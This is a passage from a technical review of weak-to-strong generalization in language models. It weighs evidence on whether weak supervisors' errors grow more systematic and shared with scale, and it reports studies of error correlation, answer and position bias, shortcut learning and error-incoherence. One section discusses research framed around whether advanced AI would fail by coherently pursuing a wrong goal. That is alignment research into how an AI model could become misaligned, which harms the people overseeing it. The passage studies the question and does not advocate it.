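| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

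On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised agreement by 7.6 percentage points and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6. On Helm, sharing a developer raised it by 2.2 points. More accurate models agreed more even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. Their coefficients imply that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, should agree about 5 points more than an average pair on HuggingFace and about 14 points more on Helm. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the better models also had more correlated errors.

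The same coefficients support the view less clearly for weaker models. Two HuggingFace models that are each one standard deviation below average should agree only 0.4 points less than an average pair, and they would still pick the same wrong answer about three times as often as random guessing. On Helm, such a pair falls 8 points below average, which fits the view better. Neither result is much evidence about very weak supervisors. Kim and colleagues, for example, built the HuggingFace sample from the 500 most accurate of about 2,000 models.

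Their measure also has no counterpart in two-class tasks, where two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. Bauer uses the 60% figure as a starting value for the common share, but only as an order of magnitude. The figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it doesn't give the share of a model's errors that are common.

Accuracy only partly explains shared failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) scores pairs of models on how differently they produce their answers. Its measure of correlated failure was 0.167 in the least diverse fifth of pairs and 0.086 in the most diverse fifth, and diverse pairs still had less correlated failure after adjusting for capability.

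### A correlation of 0.77 in forecasting

The highest figure, an average pairwise correlation of 0.77 between models' errors, comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked three commercial models that are no longer at the frontier, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of each of 568 real events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers had probably appeared in the training data.

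This number is much weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome coded as 0 or 1, so both models' errors contain the same outcome. If two forecasters independently pick numbers at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the events happen, their errors will still have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

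All three models in the same study overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of systematic error. A student trained on their forecasts would probably learn this bias. But the comparison included no small models, so it can't show whether the bias grows or shrinks as models improve.

### Shared errors that a student would not learn

Supervisors' errors can be correlated without being learnable. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are easy and half are hard, and two supervisors each get 5% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones wrong, independently of each other. Each is 75% accurate, and their error consistency is 0.21, although they share no misconceptions. Even on the hard questions, most of the labels are right, so a student with enough similar examples would average the errors away as if they were random.

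This probably does not explain the whole trend that Goel and colleagues found, because the similarity persisted when they checked within groups of about equally hard questions. It could still explain part of the trend, since questions that are equally hard on average can be hard for different models.

Errors can also be easy to learn without being correlated. In the earlier example of the two length rules, one supervisor always picks the longer answer and the other always picks the shorter, so they never fail on the same question. If each is right half the time, their error consistency is −1, the lowest possible, although a student could learn either rule.

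Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can make models' errors look more correlated as the models become more accurate. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions and both models are marked wrong on all of them, while their real mistakes are independent. Their error consistency is 0.04 if both models are really 60% accurate, but 0.36 if both are 95% accurate, because the questions with wrong keys then account for a large part of their apparent errors. This effect is probably small in Goel and colleagues' data, where even strong models were far from perfect. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, scored 51% on a filtered version of MMLU-Pro.

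Labelling mistakes may matter more for *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 frontier models. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixed set of largely solved questions and 0.38 on a hard set from MMLU-Pro. All the models failed together on about 3% of each set, far more often than a simple statistical model based on those correlations predicts. Those questions could be worded in ways that mislead every model, or they could have wrong answer keys. But wrong keys can't explain all correlation between errors. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between probes on a carefully curated set of claims with almost no labelling mistakes, and 0.19 on the dataset with the most mistakes.

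The larger gap in the evidence concerns the smallest models. The 130 models include a few very small ones, such as Pythia-160M, but the leaderboard tested them with five worked examples in the prompt. A weak-to-strong supervisor is finetuned on thousands of examples and usually answers two-class questions, so it may make quite different mistakes.

### Similarity and what the student gains

Goel and colleagues also ran the weak-to-strong experiment, with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students of 7 to 9 billion, and 15 of the tasks that Burns and colleagues used. In each of the 180 runs, they measured CAPA between supervisor and student before training, then the student's gain in accuracy from training on the weak labels.

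| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

These averages imply a PGR of about 0.46. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation comes from differences in accuracy. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, it weakened to −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in gain.

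If supervisors become more similar to their students as they improve, this result suggests that the students will gain less from them. But the experiment doesn't show that this happens as a supervisor gets stronger on a given task. Similarity varied mostly between tasks and hardly at all between pairs of models on the same task, so the correlation mainly reflects smaller gains on tasks where the models were more similar.

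The result can also be explained without learnable errors. Goel and colleagues think that students benefit from knowledge that the supervisor has and they lack. The weak-to-strong student correctly answered 42% of the test questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong. A supervisor that resembles its student has less of this extra knowledge to pass on, regardless of the kind of mistakes it makes.

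More direct evidence comes from the questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student trained on correct labels got right. The weak-to-strong student repeated the supervisor's mistake on 44% of these in the training data, but on only 28% in the test data. Evidently some of the errors it had fitted did not carry over to new questions, which would be expected if it had memorised individual labels. Still, 28% is well above the roughly 11% of predictions that changed when a model was trained on a different random half of the data. These supervisors probably made both noise-like and systematic errors, but all four were fairly strong, so the proportions can't be compared with those of much weaker supervisors.

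Goel and colleagues also tried three other supervisors, including one with only 0.5 billion parameters, but dropped them because training on their labels made students worse on some tasks. These supervisors were less accurate than the students they taught. If their errors had been pure noise, a student with enough data should still have been able to improve, but about 5,000 labels per run may not have been enough. Excluding these supervisors removed some of the cases that matter most to the conjecture.

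### From scattered answers to intuitive traps

An older experiment supports the stronger claim that common errors can become more frequent in absolute terms before they disappear. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT*, gave successive OpenAI models questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

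The smallest models mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting. Larger GPT-3 models increasingly gave the tempting wrong answer. The ChatGPT models of 2023 mostly answered correctly.

On questions like these, a mid-sized supervisor could be a worse teacher than a tiny one. Suppose a yes-or-no version asks whether a proposed answer is right. A tiny supervisor that guesses is correct half the time, and its errors give the student no consistent wrong rule to learn. A larger one that gives the trap answer nine times out of ten teaches the student the wrong rule, while a still larger one that avoids the trap teaches the right rule. The conjecture would then hold over a middle range of supervisor sizes and fail above it.

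How much this matters depends on how common such questions are. The experiment can't measure that because its designers chose questions with traps. It also covers only one developer's models, which differed in training as well as size. By 2023, the traps already rarely misled capable models. If newer models still share traps, those traps are probably in harder material, perhaps including some of the questions that all 67 frontier models got wrong.

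The first stage is also less clear, because an answer that is neither right nor tempting may still follow a simple pattern. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models' predictions with the frequencies of short word sequences, and suggests that smaller models may have to rely more on such sequences. If a supervisor's mistakes come from familiar phrases in the question, a student could learn to predict them, even though they may look scattered to a person.

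## The view that the smallest supervisors already err systematically

A supervisor can score close to chance and still make predictable errors. If it answers "yes" to every question, it gets 50% on balanced data and is wrong whenever the correct answer is "no". A model that has learned little of a task may have a similar bias, so its low accuracy need not be a sign of randomness, contrary to the conjecture.

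Take 1,000 questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and two supervisors that each get 520 right.

| | Guessing supervisor | Habitual supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "yes" | 260 | 490 |
| Correct "no" | 260 | 30 |
| False "yes" | 240 | 470 |
| False "no" | 240 | 10 |

A student can't predict from the input which of the guesser's answers will be wrong. The habitual supervisor answers "yes" 960 times, so a student that always predicts "yes" matches 96% of that supervisor's labels. The student is right half the time, slightly less often than its supervisor, so its PGR is −0.04 with a ceiling of 100%. A supervisor that always gave the same answer would also have an error-incoherence of zero, however inaccurate it was.

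### Models that mostly give one answer

Some real models closely resemble the habitual supervisor. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from statements containing words such as "probably" and "might". Qwen3 0.6B, one of the smallest, was right 94% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 10% of the time when it was "no". On a balanced mix of questions, it would answer "yes" 92% of the time and score 52%, and about 94% of its errors would be false "yes" answers.

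The difference between those two accuracies measures a model's answer bias, which is 0 for a model that favors neither answer and 1 for one that always gives the same answer. The table shows the size of this bias but not which answer the model favors.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Answer bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 55% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60% | 0.28 |
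| Qwen3 14B | 61% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72% | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 50% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 54% | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53% | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 62% | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65% | 0.03 |

In the Qwen family, bias mostly falls with size, the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. The smallest Gemma model, Gemma 3 270M, wasn't answering at random, although it scored at chance and had little overall bias. The next larger Gemma has a strong bias, so the family's overall figures fit the conjecture better than Qwen's. One set of questions tested whether models wrongly conclude that two things are probably true together because each is probably true alone. Gemma 3 270M correctly answered "no" 7% of the time when the two things were two people attending one event, and 67% of the time when they were one person doing two things. Its overall bias was low partly because it had habits that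 pointed in opposite directions.

### Position, word overlap and length

Position bias also tends to be worst in small models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct option of every question in a standard exam benchmark at A, then at B, C and D, and recorded the largest gap in accuracy between positions. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap was 56.9 points for Qwen3 1.7B and below 20 for every larger model. Without examples, the pattern was much weaker, with gaps of 15.3 points for the 1.7B model, 6.6 for the 8B and 12.1 for the 235B. Asking Qwen3 1.7B to reason step by step cut its gap to 5.1 points, so this bias depends heavily on the prompt. The trend can reverse when models write multiple-choice questions themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), a 30B Qwen model placed its correct answers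 less evenly than some 7B or 8B models.

Relying on word overlap is a more worrying habit for a student, because the resulting errors depend on the content of the question. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The clerk thanked the judge" uses the same words as "The judge thanked the clerk" but doesn't follow from it. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested several models that are now old on such pairs. The accuracies below are for prompts with three worked examples.

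| Model | Ordinary pairs | Overlapping words, does follow | Overlapping words, does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 6B | 36% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-Chat 7B | 40% | 67% | 75% |
| LLaMA2-Chat 13B | 59% | 98% | 49% |
| LLaMA2-Chat 70B | 58% | 100% | 4% |

The habit was stronger in larger LLaMA2 models, which fits the idea that a model must be fairly capable to learn a tempting wrong rule. However, the 70B model reached 70% on the last column when it reasoned step by step, and GPT-4 scored 99% without step-by-step reasoning.

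The models in the first and last rows score similarly on overlapping pairs, but probably for different reasons. Ordinary pairs had three possible labels in equal numbers, so ChatGLM3's 36% on them is about what a model would score by always answering "follows". LLaMA2-Chat 70B did much better on ordinary pairs, so its failure seems to depend on the overlap.

Other studies of surface cues find little effect of size. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025), five cues that all pointed to the same wrong answer misled larger models only slightly less than smaller ones. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) reports that models of any size can learn a length rule from examples in a prompt, and that size does not reliably predict how well they learn it.

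Oba and Sugawara (2026) give the clearest sign of an initially random stage in *CxMP*. They tested whether models understand who did what in sentences such as "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt". A model that always picks the first name will be right about who provided the receipt but wrong about who received it, so a large gap in accuracy between the two questions reveals the habit. In two OLMo-2 models, the gaps started small, grew during training and then shrank. Oba and Sugawara interpret this as a move from random answers to shallow rules and then to accurate judgements. Similarly, the smallest models scored near chance, while mid-sized ones did very well on some sentence types and very badly on others.

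This is fairly good evidence for the conjecture, but the test detects only the habits that its paired questions distinguish. A small model could be following some other rule, as the smallest Gemma was, without showing a gap.

### What finetuning would leave

Nearly all these results come from models answering a prompt, but weak-to-strong supervisors first train on correctly labelled examples, which should remove the crudest biases. If training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss and the model can freely adjust its overall tendency to answer "yes", its average probability for "yes" ends up equal to the share of "yes" examples in the training data, which is one half if the data are balanced.

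A finetuned supervisor could still give "yes" the higher probability on 96% of questions, for instance 0.51 on those and 0.26 on the rest. But the soft labels the student trains on would then favor "yes" only slightly on those questions. The habitual supervisor is therefore a better model of a prompted 0.6B chatbot than of a finetuned one.

Training won't remove a bias that the training data supports. *Penalizing Length* (2025) examines three sizes of a model trained to score translations. For translations out of English, the models scored the shorter candidate higher 51.6%, 53.8% and 54.7% of the time, from smallest to largest. The paper's explanation is that all three learned from the same skewed data, so extra capacity did not help. These average biases are small, but the biases for individual languages were substantial, with some favoring shorter candidates and others longer ones.

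### Training an 8B student on a 0.5B supervisor

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, ran the weak-to-strong experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B, a very small finetuned model, as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement.

On this view, the supervisor's labels are stronger evidence for its rules of thumb than for the truth, because those rules produced the labels. The student still improves because pretraining has already made the correct answer more natural for it to learn, not because the supervisor's errors were random.

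Suppose a rule predicts all of a supervisor's labels, while the truth predicts 70% of them and leaves the other 30% as random mistakes. Ten labels with three mistakes then favour the rule by a factor of $1/(0.7^7 \times 0.3^3)$, or about 450. A hundred labels in the same proportions favour it by more than $10^{26}$. An ideal reasoner that considered both explanations would soon settle on the rule, however strongly it favoured the truth at first. Real students don't reason this way, and they see limited data for a limited time, which may keep them from learning the rule. This would also explain why some students improve at first and later learn their supervisor's mistakes.

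This account is an interpretation, and EleutherAI did not measure how predictable the errors were. One failed follow-up experiment gives it some, inconclusive support. The researchers labelled each input by a vote among its 50 nearest neighbours in the student's internal activations. This usually did worse than ordinary training, and on most datasets larger neighbourhoods did worse still. If the errors had been scattered among similar inputs, larger votes should have helped. But a larger neighbourhood also includes more questions with a different correct answer, so the result is consistent with either explanation. Dropping the tenth of labels that disagreed most with such votes didn't help either.

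They also stopped training when the student best predicted a held-out set of weak labels. This needs no correct labels and should detect when a student is memorising individual mistakes, but it can't detect when the student is learning the supervisor's rules, because those rules also predict the held-out labels.

### Supervisors with misleading cues

Liu, Dong and Lei's 2025 study of misleading cues, such as grass in pictures of cows, allows a more exact treatment. The supervisor's representation mixes the cue with the features that really determine the answer, while the student's keeps them somewhat further apart. The simplest case is one where the two models represent the cue in unrelated ways and the student has unlimited labels. Up to a shared constant, Liu and colleagues' formulas for the two errors then become

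$$\text{supervisor} = k + (t-s)^2 m, \qquad \text{student} = 1 + (u-s)^2 m$$

Here $s$, $u$ and $t$ are the shares of pattern-breaking examples in the supervisor's training data, in the data it labels and in the test data. The separation between ordinary and pattern-breaking examples is $m$, and $k$ is the number of cue features in the supervisor's representation plus one.

Suppose $k=2$, $m=20$, $s=0.4$ and $t=0.5$. The supervisor's error is 2.2. If the student's data has the same mix as the supervisor's ($u=0.4$), the student's error is 1, because the part due to the cue disappears. If pattern-breaking examples make up a tenth of the student's data, the student's error is 2.8, and more labels won't bring it below the supervisor's.

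The shared constant shrinks towards zero as the supervisor gets more training data, because both models can represent the right answer. These errors therefore come from the supervisor's limited training sample. The theory doesn't cover the harder case of a supervisor too simple to represent the right answer.

In the image experiments, students of supervisors trained on balanced data gained more when their own data was balanced too. When supervisors were trained on skewed data, students gained less as their own data became more balanced, even though balancing data is the usual way to counter misleading cues. A likely reason is that balanced data contains more of the images these supervisors get wrong.

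Liu and colleagues' remedy is to train the student once, keep only the examples on which it is most confident, and train it again with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. If the student gives a label probability $p$, the loss is $(1-p^q)/q$, with $q$ between 0 and 1. For a label given 1% probability, the loss is 1.8 with $q=0.5$, compared with 4.6 under cross-entropy, so a wrong label has less influence on a confident student. The method doesn't require identifying which examples break the pattern.

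The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative gain ranged from 4% to 12% across the four datasets, and accuracy on the worst-served group rose by 21% on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds usually match the kind of bird. Training on all the examples instead of only the confident ones lowered accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points, and going back to cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 3.5 points.

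### Errors that a threshold can fix

Even a thoroughly systematic supervisor may do little harm, because some consistent biases are easy to correct. The habitual supervisor answers "yes" to 98% of the questions where that is right and to 94% of those where it is wrong. A student that learns these rates and answers "yes" whenever its predicted probability of "yes" is above 0.5 will always answer "yes", but with a cutoff of 0.96 it will get every question right. When the two classes are known to be balanced, finding this cutoff requires no correct labels, because it splits the student's predictions in half.

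With limited data, the habitual supervisor is the better teacher. Suppose the data comes in groups of 100 similar questions that share an answer, and the habitual supervisor's rare "no" labels fall at random within each class. Labeling a group "no" when it has at least four "no" labels, and "yes" otherwise, is right 86% of the time. The guesser's errors are scattered, and a majority vote of its labels is right for only about 62% of groups, as in the earlier example.

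Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, show that this kind of correction works on real models, though they applied it to the models' own answers and not to a student's. For yes-or-no questions, their method answers "yes" when

$$\log\frac{p(\text{yes}\mid x)}{p(\text{no}\mid x)} > \text{the average of this quantity over 100 balanced questions}$$

The correction raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 59% to 88% on simple reading-comprehension questions. An older method that needs only unlabelled questions did nearly as well, at 85.5%. A misplaced cutoff therefore accounted for nearly 30 percentage points of error. The same model gained almost nothing on four-choice questions, where it had less bias to correct. When the corrections were moved to another model or prompt format, they kept most of their benefit only about a tenth of the time.

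EleutherAI's results leave out errors caused by a badly placed cutoff, because the researchers scored models by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones regardless of the cutoff. Any errors that their student avoided copying must have been of some other kind.

A single cutoff can't correct errors that depend on content. The smallest Gemma answered "no" far too rarely to one wording and much more often to the other, so a shift large enough to fix the first would also change the second. LLaMA2-Chat 70B would need one cutoff for sentences with overlapping words and another for the rest, and choosing them requires knowing about the overlap in advance. The label errors on the longest prompts also depended on content, and students learned them quickly.

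Errors tied to content can still be harmless if the student cannot represent them, but it may be impossible to tell from the weak labels alone whether they are harmless. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs, supervisors and student that differ only in the correct answers. Training on the first supervisor's labels raises the squared error by 1 in one situation and lowers it by 3 in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two situations.

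## The view that stronger models err less consistently on hard tasks

Under the conjecture, mistakes should become more consistent as models improve. Hägele and colleagues found signs of the opposite on hard questions, where a larger share of the remaining error varied between attempts in larger models. They were studying whether advanced AI would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. The finding would help weak-to-strong learning, because a student may be able to average erratic mistakes away. But the study repeatedly sampled models that reason before they answer, and most weak supervisors don't work that way.

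### Bias and variance on one question

Suppose a model answers the same question many times, and write each answer as a probability distribution $f$ over the options. If $c$ is the correct option, the error is the average of $-\log f(c)$, the usual cross-entropy loss. The model's typical answer $\bar f$ is a geometric mean of its answers, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\bar{f}(o) \propto \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\log f(o)]\big)$$

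The error then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log f(c)]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{-\log \bar{f}(c)}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar{f}\,\|\,f)\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, so bias measures how wrong the typical answer is, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from it. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error.

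In the main tests across model sizes, each answer was a single letter, which puts all the probability on one option. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so Hägele and colleagues gave every other option a probability of about one in a trillion. As *An Investigation of Model Coherence* shows, the terms then reduce to roughly

$$\text{error} \approx (1-p_c)L, \qquad \text{bias}^2 \approx (p_m-p_c)L, \qquad \text{variance} \approx (1-p_m)L$$

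where $p_c$ is the share of correct answers, $p_m$ is the share that match the model's most common answer, and $L$ is about 27.6. Suppose two models each answer a four-option question 30 times, and the correct answer is A.

| | A | B | C | D | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent model | 3 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 22.1 | 2.8 | 0.11 |
| Scattered model | 3 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 0.56 |

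Both models are right 10% of the time and have the same total error, 24.9. Most of the first model's error is bias, a steady preference for B, while more than half of the second's is variance. When a model's most common answer is right, its bias is close to zero, so nearly all its error counts as variance.

### Results by model size and reasoning length

On the main multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues used ten sets of worked examples and took three answers to each question with each set, so the variation in answers includes the effect of changing the prompt. They tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and three older commercial reasoning models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini). The tasks included MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), programming problems and questions about AI safety.

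To study the effect of model size, they grouped questions by difficulty, measured by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them, since models were less accurate on questions that took longer. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors. On the hardest group, error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. Results on GPQA were similar. Gemma 3 models also became more incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

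Hägele and colleagues got a clearer result from a synthetic task. They trained small transformers, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models ended up closer to the target, and bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. The task is very different from labelling text, because each step starts from the result of the model's previous one and small deviations can build up.

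Reasoning length had a stronger effect than model size. Errors were less consistent on questions that models reasoned about for longer. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of all sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length. To rule out differences between questions, Hägele and colleagues split each question's answers at the median reasoning length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although it was about as accurate as the shorter half.

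A LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, offers a different explanation, that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one. This would be a property of the questions, not of the models. The explanation weakens any general claim about how models fail, but it matters less for a student model, which would receive more variable labels from long reasoning either way. Deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4.

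### Is the trend just a result of higher accuracy?

Critics on LessWrong objected that a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent under the measure. They also argued that the results across model sizes were mixed, with error-incoherence flat or falling in most of the tests. Hägele and colleagues agreed about the broken model but replied that they were measuring the make-up of errors, not their number. They revised the paper and their summary to make this explicit, and the summary now describes an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence. They still maintain that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate error-incoherence.

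A broken model that always gives the same answer has low error-incoherence, which is a problem if low incoherence is supposed to show purposeful behaviour. For labels, the low score is correct, because a student can easily learn to give one fixed answer.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* makes a more damaging objection. Over a set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly

$$\frac{\text{share of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to that question}}{\text{share of answers that are wrong}}$$

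Suppose a small model is usually right on 40 of 100 questions and usually wrong on the other 60. One answer in five differs from its usual one, and on the 60 questions these different answers are wrong too. Then 20% of its answers differ from its usual ones and 68% are wrong, so its error-incoherence, the ratio of the two, is 0.29. A larger model is usually right on 80 questions, and one answer in ten differs from its usual one. Its error-incoherence is 10% divided by 28%, or 0.36. The larger model changes its answers half as often but has higher error-incoherence because it makes far fewer consistent mistakes.

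The same paper applies four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They also fell on GPQA, so larger models were more consistent even on hard questions.

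The original finding is still relevant to the conjecture, which is also about the make-up of errors, but this changes what the finding means for a student. The variable share of errors can rise because the supervisor makes fewer consistent mistakes, much as the seed-dependent share rose in larger BERT models. The student then benefits from the drop in consistent mistakes, and the variable ones were not the main obstacle.

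Other studies find that small models are less consistent. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. With settings that kept randomness low, models of 2 to 8 billion parameters typically answered 50% to 80% of the questions consistently, and models of 50 to 80 billion seemed much more consistent. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that among Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B, the larger ones were more consistent across rewordings of a question. Both results fit the idea that the smallest supervisors are the noisiest. However, both measures include right answers as well as wrong ones, so a model can look more consistent just because it is right more often.

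Capable models also make many consistent mistakes on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people ran the same GPQA questions with different prompts, and GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of them no matter who ran them. Some of these mistakes may come from the order of the options, since the model chose D too rarely whatever D contained, and a few of the questions seem to be ambiguous or have wrong answer keys.

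Finetuning may affect consistency more than size does. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* also asked models clear questions 20 times each and grouped the answers into positions, treating two answers as different positions if no one could sincerely hold both. Sixteen commercial models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 finetuned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. Weak supervisors are also finetuned, but they label only the task they were trained on, while most of these questions were unrelated to the GPT-4.1 model's finetuning task.

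### What averaging removes

Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in batches of up to 32. Averaging $E$ answers cut the variance in proportion to $1/E$ and left the bias unchanged. (This is exact for squared error. With the KL version, bias fell slightly because of the tiny probabilities added to avoid infinite logarithms.) If $B$ is the squared bias and $V$ the variance of a single answer, error-incoherence becomes

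$$\frac{V/E}{B+V/E}$$

If half of a model's error is variance, averaging four answers lowers the total error by 37.5% and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging 32 answers lowers error-incoherence to 0.03 and the total error to just above half its original value. Averaging more answers cannot bring the total error below that half.

Unlike averaging probabilities, voting keeps only the most common answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with two options, adding more answers makes the vote almost certain to be right if a single answer is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if less than half. With 15 answers, the vote is correct 79% of the time on a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, but only 21% of the time on one it gets right 40% of the time. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes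 Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier". Voting helps least on hard questions, since *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty.

Voting can turn harmless errors into harmful ones. Suppose a supervisor labels a large group of two-option questions that share an answer and that the student treats alike. The supervisor is right 90% of the time on two-fifths of them and 40% of the time on the rest. With one sampled answer per question, 60% of the labels are right (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4), so a student that follows the majority learns the right answer. With a majority vote over many sampled answers per question, only the labels on the first two-fifths are right, so the student learns the wrong answer. Averaging the sampled answers into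 a soft label avoids this, because the right answer still gets 60% of the total probability across the group.

### When the variation reaches the student

How much of this applies to weak supervisors depends on how they produce their labels.

| Label for each input | Variation between attempts |
|---|---|
| One sampled answer | Reaches the student as noise |
| Average of $E$ sampled answers | Shrinks in proportion to $1/E$ |
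| Probability computed directly from the input | Never arises |

If the supervisor gives option $o$ with probability $p(o\mid x)$ and the student's probability is $q(o\mid x)$, the student's expected loss on a sampled label $\tilde y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(\tilde{y}\mid x)\big] = -\sum_{o} p(o\mid x)\log q(o\mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the loss on the soft label $p$. A student trained on sampled answers therefore learns from the soft labels plus random noise. With enough data, it should learn the same thing as a student trained on the soft labels themselves.

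Sampled labels can make weak-to-strong generalization look more impressive than it is. Suppose a supervisor gives the right answer 80% of the time on 90% of questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Its answers are right 74% of the time overall. A student that learns the supervisor's usual answer to each question is right 90% of the time, for a PGR of 0.62 with a ceiling of 100%. But the supervisor would also score 90% if it answered each question many times and chose the most common answer, so the student's gain comes only from averaging the supervisor's answers.

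The soft labels of a finetuned classifier contain none of this noise. Where a reasoning model would answer A in six attempts out of ten, a classifier might give A a probability of 0.6 every time. Rounding that label to the more likely class has the same effect as taking a majority vote over unlimited attempts, including the risk of settling on the wrong class. Hägele and colleagues don't test whether larger classifiers give less decisive labels on the hard inputs they get wrong, which would be the closest counterpart to their finding.

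Training is the remaining source of randomness. Xu and colleagues suggest averaging several trained supervisors to approximate the average supervisor in their bound. This can remove mistakes specific to one training run, which running the same classifier again cannot do.

Some weak-to-strong methods sample a supervisor's answers repeatedly and use the variation to choose labels. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), a supervisor was more likely to be right when it repeated its answer, and filtering out unreliable answers improved the student. Shi and colleagues also found that labels became more accurate as they required more consistency.

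Filtering out the questions that a supervisor answers inconsistently removes the errors that a student could most easily have averaged away. Suppose a supervisor always gets 600 of 1,000 two-option questions right, always gets 200 wrong and guesses on the other 200. One sampled answer per question gives about 700 right labels and 300 wrong ones, of which about 100 are due to chance. Dropping the inconsistent questions raises accuracy from about 70% to 75% but leaves the 200 consistent errors in place. The filter still helps if data is scarce.

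### Errors that vary but are still shared

Hägele and colleagues' results and the evidence that better models make more similar mistakes can both be true, because the results concern repeated answers from a single model and the evidence concerns which questions different models get wrong. Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Both always get 80 of them right, and the other 20 contain a trap that each model falls for some of the time, independently on each attempt. The correlations below follow from the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use for shared errors. The last column assumes that the student can recognise the trap and has plenty of examples.

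| How often the trap works | Accuracy of each model | Correlation between their errors | Error-incoherence | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 88% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 40% of the time | 92% | 0.35 | 1.00 | 100% |

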